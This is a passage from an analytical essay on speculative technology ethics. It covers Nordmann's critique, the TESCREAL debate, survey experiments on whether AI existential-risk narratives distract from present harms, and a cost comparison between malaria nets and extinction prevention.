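He was writing mainly about human enhancement, but gray goo fits his description well. Members of the Foresight Institute spent years debating rules for replicators that nobody has built, while companies were already selling products that contained nanoparticles of uncertain toxicity. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto complained that there was too little serious work on the ethics of nanotechnology. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, thought there was by then too much speculative work on the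 subject.

Nordmann also shows how a projected trend can contain an unstated "if". The draft minutes of a workshop reported that paralysed patients using a brain–computer interface could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later, which Nordmann dates to 2006. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, patients might match natural speech by 2020. That date fits neither exponential nor linear growth. Speech at 150 words a minute is roughly 6,000 bits a minute on the same scale. Patients would reach that speed by about 2013 if their rate kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but would need more than 600 years if it kept rising by the same number of bits each year.

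Later research weakened the case for Nordmann's scepticism. He had given privacy from mind-reading machines as an example of a premature debate. In 2023 two American teams each reported an implant that turned a patient's attempted speech into text, one at 62 words a minute and the other at 78, about half the speed of normal speech. In 2025 researchers at Stanford decoded some sentences that patients only imagined saying, and tested a mental password to stop the device from revealing private thoughts.

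Nordmann was also too hard on Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within fifty years. He accused Bostrom of treating a lack of certainty as a reason to take the idea seriously. He also called such a future "incredible", but twenty years later it is much easier to believe.

### Why anyone would start early

Nordmann offered global warming as a better model, because people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He wanted futurist claims tested in a similar way. According to Soft Machines, he proposed that historians and statisticians assess Kurzweil's thesis of exponential growth, and he supported Altmann's call for a scientific academy to examine Drexler's nanotechnology.

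This is good advice, but a test may not settle the matter. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing and concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually do. Governments still had to decide whether to prepare for them.

Waiting also makes a technology harder to restrict, because companies and armies come to depend on it. Biologists agreed not to build mirror bacteria when few people had anything to lose by it. If they had waited until a drug company was making its products in mirror cells, the same restraint would have been far harder. In *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, the philosopher Diane Michelfelder gives another reason not to wait, which is that speculation lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked.

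In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends early analysis but recommends staying within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now. In the version on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, he criticizes much of the theory of existential risk as deterministic, because some of its supporters think they can predict extinction without knowing anything about the world into which people will release a superintelligence. Engineered pathogens seem to fall within Lazar's horizon and gray goo outside it. Disagreements about superintelligent AI are often about whether it falls within the horizon.

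### Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres on the TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation in "The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They connect belief in the Singularity to six other ideologies. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism (Max More's movement), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

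Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and the hope of a utopia built by artificial general intelligence. They trace the movements' values to twentieth-century eugenics, a connection Correia had suggested in 2010. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In Gebru and Torres's view, companies inspired by these ideas build systems that harm marginalized people and concentrate power, then use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

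Ozy Brennan objected that year in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, that Gebru and Torres treat very different groups as a single movement. The disagreements are large. Andreessen admires Kurzweil but lists existential risk among his enemies, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. Gebru and Torres could reply that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both put superhuman AI at the centre of the future, but the two men have different goals.

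The history also proves less than Gebru and Torres suggest. Huxley's views on eugenics do not make it a worse idea to test blood samples for new viruses. Gebru and Torres's practical recommendation is stronger because it does not depend on the history. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, since engineers can test whether a system does a particular job safely but cannot test one that is supposed to do everything.

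### Does fear of extinction reduce concern about present harm?

Critics who say that distant dangers crowd out present ones claim both that attention to distant dangers reduces attention to present ones and that present harms deserve the attention more. The first claim is empirical and the second is moral, and either could be true without the other.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested on individuals the empirical claim that distant dangers crowd out present ones. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

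Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines and their opening lines. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

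In the first study, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the ratings for immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. The second study gave the critics some support. Readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study instead found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The published p-value implies a 95 per cent range from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as the one in the second study is unlikely.

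*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats these results as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified, because a participant can rate every danger highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The experiments also could not measure how years of news coverage affect a legislature. The ratings don't test Horgan's complaint either, because they compare some harms from AI with others, and he was worried about famine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar point about funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues,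 who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

### Evidence from money and law

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues examine distraction at the level of institutions. They draw on articles and interviews to reconstruct the critics' argument that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

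Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the fear of AI and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found in 2023 that funding for AI ethics organizations had continued and that public interest in present harms had held steady or grown.

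They conclude that the argument lacks empirical support, though they grant that some distraction may occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check most of the examples. The larger weakness in their case is that nobody knows which laws California would have passed if people had never discussed extinction.

The critics have a better example in Britain, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias. The institute had grown out of a taskforce set up in 2023, when ministers were worried about extreme risks. But it is a research body, and the regulators who enforce discrimination and privacy law kept their powers. The institute's new priorities also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms.

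Experts do not seem to have converged on extinction as their main worry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8 per cent of the experts, followed by the centralization of power and then disinformation. If the choices had been evenly spread, 12.5 per cent would have chosen each area. However, the five-year limit favoured nearer dangers, so the study is weak evidence of how much these experts worry about distant ones.

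The public may be even harder to distract from present dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for organizations that try to influence public opinion on AI, report that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern.

### What present victims are owed

In Swoboda and colleagues' version of the distraction argument, the conclusion is that talk of extinction distracts people from real harms. The argument includes no moral premise and no claim about how people should divide their attention.

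Swoboda and colleagues examine a second argument, which is closer to the moral claim. According to this argument, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, greed and poor regulation. On this view, society already has good reasons to reduce these failings, so it has little need to spend much on superintelligence scenarios. The argument is attractive because money spent on reducing the failings would help people now, whether or not a superintelligence ever appears. Swoboda and colleagues reply that society can both reduce the failings and study superintelligence, that researchers may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most, and that people may get only one chance to deal with a superintelligence.

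In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

A rough calculation shows how low the bar can be. Suppose that a billion dollars spent on malaria nets saves 200,000 lives, at $5,000 each. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the same money spent on preventing extinction would save as many lives on average if it lowered the probability by

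200,000 / 8 billion = 0.0025 per cent,

or one in 40,000. But researchers have measured the benefits of nets in randomized trials, and nobody can measure so small a change in the probability of extinction. A funder who accepted every guess above one in 40,000 would never buy another net. Nordmann's demand that people test the "if" is a useful protection against this.

The calculation also assumes the money can go wherever it does the most good, which is reasonable for a charity but not for a company that is causing harm. If a company's hiring software rejects qualified people because of their race, the company owes them a remedy, however much it spends on preventing extinction.
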